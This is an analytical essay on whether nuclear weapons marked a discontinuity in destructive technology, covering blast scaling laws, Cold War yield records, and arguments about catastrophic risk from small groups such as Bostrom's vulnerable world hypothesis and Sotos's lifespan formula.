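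One critic replied to Christiano that measuring in dollars and tons of TNT treats a long bombing campaign as equivalent to a single flight, and proposed measuring the time needed to destroy a target instead. By that measure, the atomic bomb brought an abrupt change, provided the aircraft could reach its target. Others doubted that it could have. The American monopoly lasted from July 1945 to August 1949, but for most of that time the United States had few usable bombs, and new jet fighters could have shot down its slow bombers. The strategic advantage may therefore have grown over several years.

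On Dupuy's index, which scores weapons for use against massed soldiers, the 20-kiloton bomb scores 16 times as high as the Second World War fighter-bomber. Scores had risen by nearly 5 per cent a year from the French field gun of 1897 to that aircraft, and at that rate a 16-fold rise takes about 60 years. The bomb was therefore about 60 years ahead of this trend, compared with thousands of years ahead of the other, and on cost it was no improvement on TNT.

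### How much of the jump was physics

Grace (2015), in *AI and the Big Nuclear Discontinuity*, attributes the jump in explosive power to the large difference between chemical and nuclear energy, with no energy source of intermediate size. She argues against attributing it to critical mass, the minimum amount of material needed to sustain a nuclear chain reaction. She points out that chemical explosives also rely on chain reactions, and that nobody knew concentrating uranium mattered until after the discovery of fission. Even if bombs had grown steadily stronger from 1938 to 1945, each year would have brought about a thousand years of progress at the old rate.

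Chemical fuels and explosives span a narrow range of energy densities. An energy table in AI Impacts' *What's up with nuclear weapons?* lists gunpowder at 3 megajoules per kilogram, TNT at 4.6 and petrol at 44.4, though petrol releases that much only by burning with oxygen from the air. Better chemistry could hardly have closed a several-thousandfold gap. Christiano likewise attributes the jump to physics having "a discrete list of kinds of potential energy". He gives a smaller role to the chain reaction, which makes a weak or unreliable nuclear weapon no cheaper than a strong one and so helps to explain why no series of feeble early models came first.

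Korzekwa, who also works at AI Impacts, thinks that the energy gap does not explain everything. He says the first version of a new technology is usually almost useless, and the bomb is the clearest exception he knows. In the LessWrong discussion of *Observed patterns around major technological advancements*, he argued that the laser's physical advantage over older light sources was at least as large as that of nuclear over chemical explosives, yet the first laser was not very useful. Lasers were cheap to build and improve by trial and error. He estimated that the uranium in the Hiroshima bomb was worth something like a billion dollars, so the Manhattan Project had strong reasons to solve the practical problems before testing anything. His account of the timing seems right. If fissile material had been cheap, the project might have tested some clumsy devices first, even with the same physics,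 and outsiders might have had more warning.

In *Discontinuous progress in history*, Grace (2020) lists four features of the nuclear case that might matter: a new source of energy, spending of about $23 billion in 2018 dollars, the late realisation that such a weapon was possible, and the critical mass. A single case isn't enough to separate their effects. She also surveyed 38 technological trends and found ten events that each put at least one trend more than a century ahead. She links two of them, the bomb and a high-temperature superconductor, to major changes in basic science. Others, such as an Egyptian pyramid and an oversized steamship, seem to owe more to a decision to build something unusually large. The eight trends closest to basic physics were not especially prone to jumps. New physics is therefore a good explanation for the largest jump in explosives but not for technological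 jumps in general.

Jumps of this size were rare, at about one per trend per thousand years. The rate for technology in general is probably even lower, because AI Impacts looked for cases that people already suspected of being abrupt.

### The index's makers on discontinuity

The Historical Evaluation and Research Organization built the index that now supplies the best-known evidence for a trend, but its historians rejected the idea of a law in their 1964 report. They wrote that nothing in the record establishes "an immutable law of nature which applies to weapons", that weapons and their effects do not form a continuum, and that the atomic bomb was "a discontinuity of unprecedented magnitude". They were answering scholars and officers who saw nuclear weapons as the latest in a long series of frightening inventions. Armies had learned to cope with the earlier ones, these scholars and officers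 argued, and presumably would again. They recalled that a medieval pope had banned the crossbow as inhuman and that early 20th-century writers had thought machine guns made war impossible.

This does not contradict the index, since one can score the weapons of every age without assuming that the scores follow a curve. The historians were also asking a narrower question, whether armies could learn to fight with nuclear weapons as they had with others. Their answer still counts against simple extrapolation, because they found no earlier weapon that had changed the balance of power by its destructiveness alone, before anyone had worked out tactics for it.

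They identified three earlier discontinuities in tactics and organisation: gunpowder weapons, the rifled musket with its elongated bullet, and the combination of automatic weapons and high explosives. Gunpowder fits the physics view because it replaced muscle with chemical energy, but the other two used no new source of energy. According to the report, a black-powder shell of the American Civil War burst into two to five fragments, while a light high-explosive shell of the 1880s produced more than a thousand lethal ones. TNT holds only about 50% more energy per kilogram than gunpowder. Destructive capability could evidently jump with little change in energy per kilogram, so a flat trend in that measure is not evidence that weapons had stopped improving.

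The report also places the main advances after 1830 in four clusters: the 1840s, 1883 to the mid-1890s, 1916–17 and 1944–45. The first two came about 15 years after major wars, once budgets had recovered and people had had time to think about the lessons of the fighting. The last two came during wars, when governments suddenly paid for ideas that individuals had already had. The historians were certain that the U.S. Congress between the wars would never have voted billions for the Manhattan Project. If they are right, the war largely determined when the nuclear jump happened, although physics set its size.

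### The search for a smooth measure

One commenter on LessWrong objected to looking for patterns in such histories at all. The commenter wrote that people who wanted to explain away the nuclear discontinuity had found a measure, yield per dollar, on which the early bombs were unremarkable. In the commenter's view, the world changed after 1945 because physics permits an explosive about a million times as energy-dense as chemical ones. No trend in conventional explosives could have produced that figure, and before the bomb nobody would have thought to plot the trend. If people can choose the measure and the period afterwards, they can fit every invention to some smooth trend, so the claim "explains everything and therefore nothing".

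Korzekwa replied that he had described something that usually happens, not proposed a law, and that he had given reasons why it did not happen with the bomb. The critic accepted most of the facts but still objected to the method.

The objection is a good one, but it applies to both sides. The critic showed how easy it is to find a jump by pointing out that the first transatlantic telegraph cable cut the delay in communication more than ten-million-fold. But according to Grace's survey, the cable took 16 hours to transmit 98 words, so a ship was faster for messages longer than about 1,400 words. The size of that jump therefore depends on the length of the message. A fairer test would fix the measure in advance, based on what limits the people who might use the weapon. Energy per kilogram is the better measure if they are short of aircraft, and energy per dollar if they are short of money.

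The critic also proposed forecasting from physical limits. In the early 20th century, scientists could have used the measured masses of uranium and the lighter atoms it splits into to estimate how powerful a nuclear explosive could be. The later record partly supports this approach. The first bombs were 4,500 times as strong as TNT, far short of a million, but Grace puts the best by 1960 at 5 million times. The physical limit was a much better guide to the bombs of 1960 than the history of explosives was. However, it could not have shown when or whether anyone would find a way to release the energy.

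*Uncontrollable super powerful explosives*, a parable on the same forum, illustrates this difficulty. Two researchers in the late 19th century disagree about whether vastly stronger explosives are coming. Their only hint of an unknown energy source is the Sun. One reader called the example cherry-picked, because similar reasoning in the 19th century could have predicted personal jetpacks and routine travel to Mars. Another noted that the Sun releases very little power for its size, so its existence does not show that anyone could release such energy in a burst. A defender answered that readers should judge each argument by what the two researchers knew, not by what happened later. By that standard, the researcher who expected a catastrophe had a possibility worth investigating but little basis for a confident forecast.

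### Forecasting when progress comes in steps

If the largest increases come in steps, past trends give poor warning of them. Grace (2015), in *The Biggest Technological Leaps*, argues that measuring how fast AI is progressing and how far it has to go is much less helpful if progress is abrupt than if it is gradual. For nuclear weapons, the warning lasted less than seven years, from the discovery of fission to the first test. Even Manhattan Project scientists gave widely varying estimates of the first test's yield, and some expected the device to fail entirely.

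A sudden jump also leaves a society no time to live with a capability just below a threshold. The 2,430-fold rise in explosive strength took three years. If strength had instead doubled every ten years, the same rise would have taken about 112 years, and governments could have reacted to each stage. People who reject the trend may therefore have more reason than those who accept it to worry that a threshold will be crossed suddenly, although they have less reason to believe any particular date.

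Growth often changes pace after a jump, too. In 15 of the trends Grace surveyed, the growth rate changed sharply at least once, and in 14 of those at least one such change coincided with a discontinuity. She describes this as a quick observation that needs checking. If it holds, forecasters should not assume that growth will return to its old rate after a jump.

Some jumps are foreseeable. The first intercontinental missiles cut the minimum time for delivering a weapon between Moscow and New York from about 14 hours to about 24 minutes. A missile that flies unpowered for most of its journey must travel very fast to cover that distance, so anyone who had followed the steady improvement of rockets could have predicted that delivery times would fall sharply once rockets had the range. Record speeds for crossing the Atlantic would not have helped predict this, because they did not include rockets,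 which could not yet make the crossing.

The high-explosive shell and the intercontinental missile brought large jumps in destructive capability without any new form of energy. This weakens one possible reassurance from the physics view, that great jumps should be rare because they require new forms of energy, which are rare in human history. Even a long wait for the next discovery in physics would not rule out another sudden rise.

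## The case that damage grows more slowly than explosive energy

The damage from an explosion grows more slowly than its energy. A bomb with 1,000 times the energy of another sends its blast only ten times as far and flattens only 100 times as much ground. Analysts who stress this rule think measures based on energy exaggerate how much more destructive weapons have become. Many add that the slower growth in damage helps explain why governments stopped building ever larger bombs in the 1960s.

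### The cube-root rule

An explosion in air creates a blast wave, a sudden rise in pressure that spreads in every direction. Its energy has to fill a sphere, and the volume of a sphere grows with the cube of its radius. To produce the same pressure twice as far away, a bomb therefore needs eight times the energy. If a one-kiloton explosion (equal to 1,000 tons of TNT) produces a certain pressure at distance D₁, an explosion of W kilotons produces it at the distance

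D = D₁ × ∛W

Buildings and people stand on the ground, so the damage covers a circle, whose area grows with the square of its radius. Because the radius grows as the cube root of energy, the area grows as energy to the power of two-thirds. In the terms used for cities, the exponent β is about 0.67, so damage is sublinear in energy.

| Energy multiplied by | Blast radius multiplied by | Blast area multiplied by | Area per unit of energy |
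|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.26 | 1.59 | 79% |
| 10 | 2.15 | 4.64 | 46% |
| 100 | 4.64 | 21.5 | 22% |
| 1,000 | 10 | 100 | 10% |
| 1,000,000 | 100 | 10,000 | 1% |

Glasstone and Dolan (1977) report in *The Effects of Nuclear Weapons*, the US government's handbook on the subject, that full-scale tests confirmed the rule for yields up to the megaton range (a megaton is a million tons of TNT). They warn that no figure for weapon effects can be exact, and that two weapons of the same yield can have markedly different effects. The rule is also less dependable for light damage far from the explosion. A 17-kiloton explosion once broke windows 285 miles downwind because warm air high in the atmosphere bent the blast wave back to the ground and focused it.

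A two-thirds exponent slows the growth of blast area but does not cap it. If yields double every ten years, blast area doubles every fifteen, so it would still cross a given threshold, but later.

The objection applies only to measures of the trend based on energy, such as the relative effectiveness factor behind the "seven thousand years" of progress in 1945. Dupuy's lethality index already accounts for the rule because it scores nuclear weapons by blast area. His one-megaton bomb has 50 times the energy of his 20-kiloton bomb but only 13.6 times the score, as the two-thirds exponent predicts.

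### Brodie's argument against bigger bombs

Months after Hiroshima, *The Absolute Weapon* (Brodie, Wolfers and colleagues, 1946) examined what the atomic bomb meant for war and diplomacy. In the chapter on the weapon itself, Bernard Brodie, a strategist at Yale, used the cube-root rule to argue that much larger bombs would be a poor investment.

Brodie imagined one bomb that destroyed everything within a mile and another with 1,000 times its power. The second would destroy everything within ten miles, an area 100 times as large, so each unit of energy would do a tenth as much damage. He thought the military value per unit of energy would fall even faster, because a larger circle includes more places of no military importance. One Nagasaki-type bomb would already destroy a small or medium-sized city, and a bomb fifty times as powerful could do little more to it. Since the material for the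 bombs was scarce and expensive, he concluded that a country would do better to make more bombs than larger ones, though he allowed that the best size might still be considerably larger than the Nagasaki bomb.

Brodie also drew on the history of TNT. In theory, people had always been able to put 20,000 tons of it in one casing, but after more than forty years of use the largest single charge was about six tons. He inferred that an enormous increase in the power of the atomic bomb could be conceivable without being likely. The comparison is weaker than it looks because no aircraft could have carried 20,000 tons, so the size of TNT charges reflected the limits of transport at least as much as the poor return on large explosions.

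His forecast soon failed. He expected some progress from using the nuclear material more efficiently, but thought this progress was "bound to flatten out". He calculated that a bomb would need about 600 times the power of the one dropped on Hiroshima to destroy everything within ten miles, and treated such an increase as hypothetical. In November 1952, less than seven years after he finished his draft, the United States tested a 10-megaton device, with nearly 670 times the yield of the Hiroshima bomb.

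The new device used nuclear fusion, whereas the wartime bombs had relied on fission alone. Brodie may have been right that fission bombs would improve only so far, but he reasoned as if they were the only kind. *An unearthly spectacle* (Wellerstein, 2021), a history of the largest bomb ever exploded, reports that scientists in the American programme were making calculations for 100-megaton fusion bombs by October 1944. Brodie worked from published sources and could not have known this. His arithmetic about blast was correct, but his forecast failed because it depended on a guess about what kinds of bomb people would invent.

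### Record yields from 1945 to 1961

The table gives the yields of five explosives, each the largest of its kind or time, and the blast areas that the cube-root rule implies. The conventional bomb's yield is Brodie's estimate of the largest TNT charge in use by 1945, carried in a ten-ton bomb.

| Year | Explosive | Yield in tons of TNT | Energy relative to the first row | Blast area relative to the first row |
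|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1945 | Largest conventional bomb | 6 | 1 | 1 |
| 1945 | Hiroshima bomb | 15,000 | 2,500 | 180 |
| 1952 | First American multi-megaton test | 10 million | 1.7 million | 14,000 |
| 1954 | American "Castle Bravo" test | 15 million | 2.5 million | 18,000 |
| 1961 | Soviet "Tsar Bomba" test | 50 million | 8.3 million | 41,000 |

The areas for nuclear weapons are somewhat too high, because a large share of their energy goes into heat and radiation instead of blast. Even with this overestimate, an eight-million-fold rise in energy increases the blast area only about 41,000-fold, though that is still very fast growth for a single weapon within sixteen years. From Hiroshima to 1961, the area rose about 220-fold, doubling roughly every two years.

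The energy scholar Vaclav Smil treated the energy of explosives as a measure of their destructive power. In *Explosive Power Beats Even Moore's Law*, Smil (2022) compared explosives with computer chips, whose number of components has doubled at a fairly regular rate for decades. Intel's first microprocessor had 2,300 transistors in 1971, and the largest count half a century later was over 50 billion, about 22 million times as many. Most other technologies improved far less. During the 20th century, top travel speeds rose less than tenfold, and the tallest skyscrapers became 2.4 times as tall. Smil names the destructive power of explosives as the one advance that outdid the chips.

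Whether explosive energy grew faster than transistor counts depends on the starting point. Smil starts with the German V-2 missile, which he calls the most powerful explosive weapon of 1945. Its warhead held about 3.5 gigajoules (billion joules) of energy. The Hiroshima bomb released about 63 terajoules (trillion joules), or 18,000 times as much. The 1961 bomb released about 209,000 terajoules, or 60 million times as much as the V-2, which exceeds the rise in transistor counts. But the V-2 carried only 910 kilograms of explosive, less than a sixth of the largest conventional charge. Measured from that charge, explosive energy grew about 8-million-fold, less than transistor counts did.

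Smil's comparison is more accurate for speed. The number of transistors doubled about 24 times in fifty years, while the record yield doubled 23 times in sixteen. But transistor counts rose throughout the fifty years. About nine-tenths of the rise in yield, measured in powers of ten, came in the two intervals that brought fission and then fusion weapons, after which the record stopped rising.

### What a forecast from 1961 would have missed

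Nobody has exploded a larger bomb than the one tested in 1961. Record yields had doubled about every 17 months between Hiroshima and that test, and extending the trend for another sixteen years would have predicted a bomb of about 170,000 megatons by early 1978. Extending only the slower growth since 1954 would still have predicted more than 600 megatons. The National Interest's *How the Cold War Arms Race Meant Bigger and Bigger Bombs* puts a later Soviet test at 24.2 megatons, about half the record, and adds that this warhead later armed long-range missiles. The largest warhead now in the American arsenal yields 1.2 megatons.

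Americans were considering much larger bombs at the time. In July 1954, according to Wellerstein, the physicist Edward Teller told an American advisory committee that his laboratory was working on designs of 1,000 and 10,000 megatons. Committee members were shocked, and one thought such a weapon would contaminate the Earth. The laboratory still worked on the 1,000-megaton design for several more years. In the late 1950s the US Air Force studied the use of a 1,000-megaton weapon and concluded that it might be feasible but was not desirable, partly because lethal radioactivity might spread beyond the enemy's country.

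When the Soviet Union announced its plans in 1961, some American scientists responded with the cube-root rule. A 100-megaton bomb releases ten times as much energy as a 10-megaton bomb and weighs roughly ten times as much, but it does moderate damage out to only about 20 miles, compared with about 9. Wellerstein calls the larger bomb only a little more than twice as damaging. This is true of the radius, but one of his readers pointed out that the damaged area is more than four times as large. The scientists' argument still holds, because the area increases only 4.6 times when the weight increases about tenfold.

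American officials repeated this argument in public but seem to have found it less convincing in private. The Air Force's bomber command had been asking for a 60-megaton bomb since 1957. In March 1963 the defence secretary, Robert McNamara, set a formal requirement for the most powerful bomb that a B-52 could carry, but later that year he told Congress that the United States had "no great interest" in such weapons. His department still secretly believed after this that very large bombs were much better for destroying deep bunkers. One weapons scientist noted drily in 1962 that the military would feel good about having a few in the stockpile, although no known targets justified them.

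The Limited Test Ban Treaty of 1963 banned nuclear tests in the atmosphere, and the largest bombs were too powerful to test underground. The fireball of a 50-megaton explosion has a radius of about three miles, more than the depth of the deepest mine. By Wellerstein's account, the American government had to choose between the treaty and the superbombs. He concludes that it abandoned the superbombs because they were harder to use and had come to symbolise the ridiculousness of the arms race. Diminishing returns made them easier to give up, but the treaty and public revulsion probably mattered as much. None of these causes appeared in the record of past yields, so fitting a curve to that record could not have predicted that yields would stop growing.

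The arsenals then moved towards smaller, more accurate and more numerous warheads, with several on one missile. The cube-root rule explains why accuracy could replace yield against a small, hardened target. A warhead that lands half as far from the target can produce the same pressure there with an eighth of the energy. Falling yields are therefore poor evidence that weapons became less capable. The largest explosion was in 1961, but the ability to destroy missile silos and bunkers continued to improve after that.

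### Yield for a given weight

A second series also levelled off. In *Kilotons per kilogram*, Wellerstein (2013) plotted the yield of each type of American nuclear weapon against its weight. He used the highest reported yield and the lowest reported weight, so the chart shows the highest yield-to-weight ratio each type could have achieved.

| Weapon | Kilotons per kilogram |
|---|---|
| TNT | 0.000001 |
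| Hiroshima bomb | 0.003 |
| Nagasaki bomb | 0.004 |
| Highest ratio achieved, by a 1987 account | about 6 |
| Most advanced warheads in the American stockpile in 2013 | 2 to 3 |

The ratio of explosive yield to weight rose nearly two-thousandfold from the Hiroshima bomb to the best of the later weapons. The most efficient weapon ever in the American stockpile was a bomb of about 25 megatons developed in the late 1950s, and the warheads in service in 2013 had lower ratios. Theodore Taylor, a former weapon designer, wrote in 1987 that the best weapons had probably come close to the practical limit.

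The plateau is weaker evidence of a physical limit than it appears. Higher-yield warheads tend to have higher yield-to-weight ratios, so a military's ratio will usually fall when it switches to smaller warheads, even if its engineers become more skilled. Wellerstein also reports that in 1962 American officials thought they might manage 11 kilotons per kilogram in a 50-megaton bomb, which they never built. The officials may have been too optimistic, but governments seem to have stopped trying to raise the ratio before anyone found the limit.

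### Effects that follow other rules

The cube-root rule describes blast, but nuclear weapons also do harm in other ways. For a single explosion, the most important exception is heat, which travels outwards as light and spreads over a sphere whose surface grows with the square of its radius. In perfectly clear air, the burned area would therefore grow in proportion to the energy. An explosion with 1,000 times the energy would cause the same burns about 32 times as far away, over 1,000 times the area.

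Real air reduces this advantage because haze absorbs some of the heat. Larger explosions also release their heat more slowly. *Thermal Radiation and Its Effects*, a chapter of the handbook by Glasstone and Dolan, gives a heat pulse of about 0.4 seconds for one kiloton and more than 20 seconds for 10 megatons. The same amount of heat does less harm when it arrives slowly, since surfaces have time to lose some of it. The exponent for the burned area is therefore probably below 1, although Wellerstein notes that heat scales much better than blast. He cites a 1963 study suggesting that a 10,000-megaton weapon could start fires across an area 500 miles wide, about the size of France. Scaling up his blast figure for 10 megatons by the cube-root rule gives moderate damage across only about 190 miles. The comparison is rough because many scaling rules fail at such yields, where the explosion in effect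 blows a hole in the atmosphere.

At long range, the reach of the radiation released in the first moments grows even more slowly with explosive energy than the reach of blast. Glasstone and Dolan explain that the neutron dose falls with the square of the distance, and falls further because air absorbs and scatters neutrons. Delivering the same dose a mile farther away therefore takes a larger multiple of the energy than the square of the distance alone would require.

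Fallout, the radioactive material that comes down from the cloud, depends mainly on how much of the energy comes from fission, so it need not increase with total yield. The 15-megaton test of 1954 produced more fallout than its scientists had expected and led to the evacuation of inhabited atolls. The 1961 bomb released more than three times as much energy, but its designers had reduced the fission share to about 3 per cent, which made it one of the cleanest nuclear weapons ever tested relative to its yield.

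Some long-term harm is proportional to energy. Andrei Sakharov, the physicist who managed the 1961 project, calculated in 1958 that every megaton exploded in the atmosphere, even from a "clean" weapon, would cause about 6,600 early deaths worldwide over the next 8,000 years. The deaths would result from radioactive carbon that the explosion creates in the air. By that estimate, 100 megatons would cause 660,000 deaths, whether in one explosion or a hundred. Climate effects depend instead on how much smoke burning cities send into the upper atmosphere.

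A state can avoid the diminishing returns of larger bombs by building more bombs instead. Replacing one bomb with eight that each have an eighth of its energy keeps the total energy the same but doubles the total blast area, provided that the damaged areas do not overlap. An arsenal's total yield can therefore fall a long way, as the American total has since 1960, while the area the arsenal could destroy falls much less.

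Brodie recognised this in 1946. Some American air officers had tried to "deflate" the atomic bomb by pointing out that two days of ordinary bombing could have done the same damage to Hiroshima. Brodie agreed, but replied that if each of the 500 or more bombers needed for such a raid carried an atomic bomb, they could destroy 500 Hiroshimas in the same time.

Experts still disagreed widely about how many bombs would decide a war. Torrey (1949), in *Letters on Blackett's book*, noted that the physicist P. M. S. Blackett thought a decisive result against the Soviet Union would take thousands, while the journalist William Laurence thought fifty would be enough. Both men had a fair idea of the bomb's power, so their disagreement must have come largely from different views of how much destruction a country could endure.

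In *Implications for Military Policy*, his second chapter in the same book, Brodie (1946) identified a change that neither energy nor blast area can measure. He wrote that TNT and incendiary bombs could destroy a city just as thoroughly, but that the atomic bomb would "concentrate the violence in terms of time". The measure proposed in reply to Christiano, the time needed to destroy a target, would capture this change. People can evacuate, rebuild or negotiate during years of bombing, but they have almost no chance to do so in a single day.

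## The case that the danger lies in what small groups can do

Only states have built weapons that can destroy a city in one explosion. Some writers therefore think that records of the largest or most efficient weapon do not measure the main danger, which is how much harm one person or a small group could do with the money and skills they have. In their view, a world in which two governments can destroy civilisation may be safer than one in which ten thousand people can, even if the bombs in the second are no bigger.

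### Damage per person per dollar

The AI researcher Andrej Karpathy wrote in *Review of Richard Rhodes's The Making of the Atomic Bomb* (2016) that technology "monotonically increases the possible destructive damage per person per dollar", meaning that the figure only goes up. He attributed this to the laws of physics, which make destroying things much easier than creating them. He also called it his favourite answer to the Fermi paradox, the puzzle of why we see no sign of other civilisations. The economist Dan Klein had made a similar point in a comment quoted on Econlib (2015). He expected progress to keep lowering the cost of destruction until anyone with a device the size of a softball could destroy a city block.

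Karpathy's examples range from spears to nuclear missiles, and they fit his measure badly. Suppose one person with a $1,000 weapon could kill ten people, which is 0.01 deaths per person per dollar. A project with 100,000 workers and a $20 billion budget that could kill a million people would score 20 million times lower, so on a literal reading the atomic bomb did not raise the measure.

Karpathy probably meant something looser, such as the most harm a group of fixed size could do on a fixed budget. That is a better measure, but the atomic bomb didn't raise it in 1945 either, because ten people with a million dollars could not have built one.

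The average price per unit of energy can also mislead, because the cost of getting started matters far more to a small group. Nielsen (2023), in *Notes on the Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, cites an estimate that works out at about $8,000 per kiloton for a modern American warhead. That is $8 per ton of TNT equivalent, less than a thousandth of what TNT cost around 1920. But nobody can buy a single kiloton for $8,000, because that price depends on an industry that only a state can afford.

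### Moore's Law of Mad Science

The best-known version of the claim is an adaptation of Moore's law, the regular doubling of the number of components on a computer chip, by Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on the risks of AI. In his version, the minimum IQ needed to destroy the world falls by one point every 18 months. Futurist Speaker's *Is Moore's Law for Mad Science Inevitable?* treats this as tongue-in-cheek, which seems right, since nobody has measured any such minimum.

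Taken literally, the joke implies that a steady fall in the required IQ would make the number of people able to destroy the world double about every four years at first, and more slowly later. IQ scores follow a bell curve with an average of 100 and a standard deviation of 15. If destroying the world took an IQ of 160 today, about 250,000 of the world's 8 billion people could do it. After 22.5 years the minimum would be 145, and about 11 million people could do it, 43 times as many.

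However, an attacker would need money, materials, time and usually helpers as well as intelligence, and a fall in the required IQ would not provide these.

### The vulnerable world hypothesis

The philosopher Nick Bostrom gave the idea a more careful form in *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), which compares invention to drawing balls from a giant urn. White balls are beneficial inventions, and grey ones are moderately harmful or mixed. A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. People cannot put a ball back, because they cannot uninvent a technology. Bostrom thinks humanity has avoided a black ball so far by luck rather than care.

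Bostrom's main illustration is a thought experiment called "easy nukes". When the physicist Leo Szilard had the idea of a nuclear chain reaction in 1933, he could not have known that nuclear weapons would need materials that are very hard and expensive to produce. Bostrom imagines a world in which anyone could set off a nuclear explosion with a piece of glass, a metal object and a battery, which is impossible in reality. In that world, Szilard could persuade other physicists to stop publishing only by telling them why, which would spread the secret. If the government banned nuclear physics, some of the dismissed physicists would work out the reason. Scientists abroad would make the same discovery. Governments might then confiscate glass and batteries, but extortionists, fanatics and curious people would already have destroyed many cities. In Bostrom's optimistic version, the survivors abandon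 cities and electricity and live under constant surveillance.

The thought experiment is a convincing account of what would follow from such a discovery. It is not evidence that any such discovery is waiting to be made. Bostrom's hypothesis is that one is. If technological development continues, he proposes, people will at some point gain capabilities that make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely, unless the world leaves what he calls the "semi-anarchic default condition". That condition has three features:

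- States cannot reliably stop individuals and small groups from doing things that nearly everyone opposes.
- The world has no reliable way to solve problems that require all countries to cooperate.
- People and states have a wide range of motives, and a few would destroy civilisation even at great cost to themselves. Bostrom calls these few the "apocalyptic residual".

By devastation he means the death of at least 15 per cent of the world's population, or a drop of more than half in world output that lasts over a decade. He leaves open whether the hypothesis is true, but thinks it would be unreasonable to be confident that it is false.

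The danger Bostrom sees in small groups depends on both how easy a technology is to use and how much harm each use does. He imagines five semi-skilled people needing a year to build one small nuclear bomb. Most cities would probably survive in that world. But if the same team could produce something that killed billions in a single use, he thinks civilisation would probably last only a few years. Bostrom also describes dangers that come from the incentives of states, from many small harms that add up, or from accidents.

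Bostrom doubts that making people less violent would help much. He estimates that halving the apocalyptic residual, the number of people willing to cause such a catastrophe, would reduce this kind of risk by only 5 or 10 per cent, because nobody knows whether a catastrophe would take one willing person or many thousands. Suppose the number needed is equally likely to fall anywhere on a logarithmic scale spanning three powers of ten. Halving the number of willing people lowers it by only 0.3 of a power of ten, so it prevents about a tenth of the possible catastrophes. If the scale spans six powers of ten, it prevents about a twentieth.

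He concludes that only extremely effective policing could protect against such technologies in general. In one scenario, everyone wears a device with cameras and microphones, and computers check the recordings for signs of an attack. He calculates that this would cost about $140 per person per year, less than 1 per cent of world output. He acknowledges that such a system could make totalitarian rule easier. The economist Robin Hanson objected to this reasoning in *Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2018), a post on his blog, Overcoming Bias. He wrote that unlikely but extreme scenarios can be reasons for less government as well as for more, and that weighing one kind against the other may be very hard.

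### Recipes for ruin

Bostrom's small groups would need what Nielsen calls "recipes for ruin", which he defines as simple, inexpensive, easy-to-follow recipes that a person or small group with typical education and resources could use to do catastrophic damage to humanity. Nielsen wrote in 2024 that nobody knew of one, but he expects people to discover some eventually if research continues under today's institutions.

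Nielsen (2026) bases his argument in *Which Future?* on a model with two rising curves, one for technology's power to improve life and one for its power to destroy. He argues that both rise because both depend on the same understanding of nature. People who learn to control a system well enough to improve it can usually make it worse too. Quantum mechanics, for example, contributed to semiconductors and modern molecular biology, but also to nuclear weapons. If he is right, choosing to study only useful things won't stop destructive power from growing.

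Nielsen calls these graphs aids to intuition, not rigorous models. They have no units, so nobody can use them to calculate when the destructive curve will reach a catastrophic level. He does describe three stages. In 1900 the great powers could cause enormous harm but could not threaten human survival. By 1960 they plausibly could, though only by using a sizeable share of the world's resources. By 2026, he thinks, smaller actors could plausibly cause "world-changing destruction" with far fewer resources. The trend is clear enough, but the third stage describes a less definite harm than extinction, so the three stages do not track the same thing.

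Nielsen calls the opposite position the Friendly World Hypothesis: even without better policing or world government, people are extremely unlikely to gain capabilities that make the end of civilisation nearly inevitable. He had implicitly believed this for most of his life. One argument for it is that if an easy catastrophe were possible, it would already have happened by chance. Nielsen replies that only a tiny fraction of the possible arrangements of matter have arisen by chance, while people who understand a subject can search for the dangerous ones. He imagines a planet whose air smothers ordinary fires but whose sand would burn fiercely if anyone learned how to light it. The inhabitants would have no reason to suspect this until their chemistry was quite advanced.

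The imagined planet shows only that a long period without disaster does not rule out a recipe for ruin. It doesn't show how likely such recipes are, and Nielsen thinks people's views on that depend largely on their training. He suggests that physicists and chemists have a better feeling than economists for how much potential is hidden in matter, which may explain the disagreement but doesn't show who is right.

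How dangerous a technology is depends on people's defences as well as on physics. Something that would devastate one population might do little to another that already had protection against it, and a weapon is less dangerous if the defence against it is invented first.

### Sotos's formula for the lifespan of a civilisation

John Sotos, a physician with the California National Guard, turned the worry about small groups into a formula. Sotos (2018), in *Biotechnology and the lifetime of technical civilizations*, wanted to estimate how long civilisations remain able to communicate across space. His model has two parameters:

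- E is the number of people, groups or states that control a means of ending civilisation.
- P is the chance that any one of them will use it in a given year, whether on purpose or by accident.

Each holder has a chance of 1 − P of getting through a year without using the means. With E holders over y years, civilisation has to get through E × y such holder-years, so the chance that it survives is

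C = (1 − P)ᴱʸ

The median lifespan, after which the chance of survival has fallen to 50 per cent, is approximately 0.7 ÷ (E × P) years. Doubling either the number of holders or the chance that each will act halves the median lifespan. The table gives values calculated from this formula.

| Holders of the means (E) | P = 1 in 100,000 a year | P = 1 in 10 million a year | P = 1 in 1 billion a year |
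|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 35,000 years | 3.5 million years | 350 million years |
| 10,000 | 7 years | 690 years | 69,000 years |
| 180,000 | 5 months | 39 years | 3,900 years |
| 1 million | 25 days | 7 years | 690 years |

Sotos puts E, the number of people able to end civilisation, at about 2 today, counting the leaders of the United States and Russia. Each leader's chance of doing so must be no more than about 1 in 2,900 a year for civilisation to have a median lifespan of at least 1,000 years. If 10,000 people had the means and each had a 1 in 10 million chance of using them in a given year, the risk would reach 1 per cent in ten years. If a million people had the means, each person's yearly chance would have to be below 1 in a billion to keep the ten-year risk to 1 per cent, and Sotos thinks human nature may make that impossible.

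Lifespans are even shorter if the number of holders, E, grows. If E increases by 1 per cent a year, a median of 600 years falls to about 190. If Yudkowsky's joke were literally true and the required IQ started at 160, the median would fall from 600 years to about 28.

Sotos assumed these values of P, which nobody has measured. His evidence for E is indirect. He searched a database of medical research and found about 1.56 million author names on papers about genetic techniques from 2008 to 2015, about 180,000 of them on five or more papers. He used these counts as a rough guide to how many people might be able to exploit some future discovery. But he defines E as the number of people who could both make a weapon and deliver it on a scale that ends civilisation. Publishing five papers requires far less ability than that, and Sotos accepts that far fewer people were engineering organisms. For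 biotechnology, E could be zero at present.

In the table, the median lifespan with 180,000 holders is five months or 3,900 years, depending on the value of P. Sotos's headline result, that human civilisation has a median survival time of decades to centuries, therefore depends on the inputs he assumed and is not a forecast based on data.

He also argues that uncertainty about P would only make the outlook worse. This is correct if the holders differ from one another and he has their average right, but not if the average itself is uncertain. In the case with a median of 690 years, if P is equally likely to be zero or twice the assumed value, its average is unchanged but the chance of surviving 690 years rises from 50 per cent to about 62 per cent. The chance of surviving 6,900 years rises from 0.1 per cent to about 50 per cent, because a civilisation in which nobody would ever use the means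 survives indefinitely.

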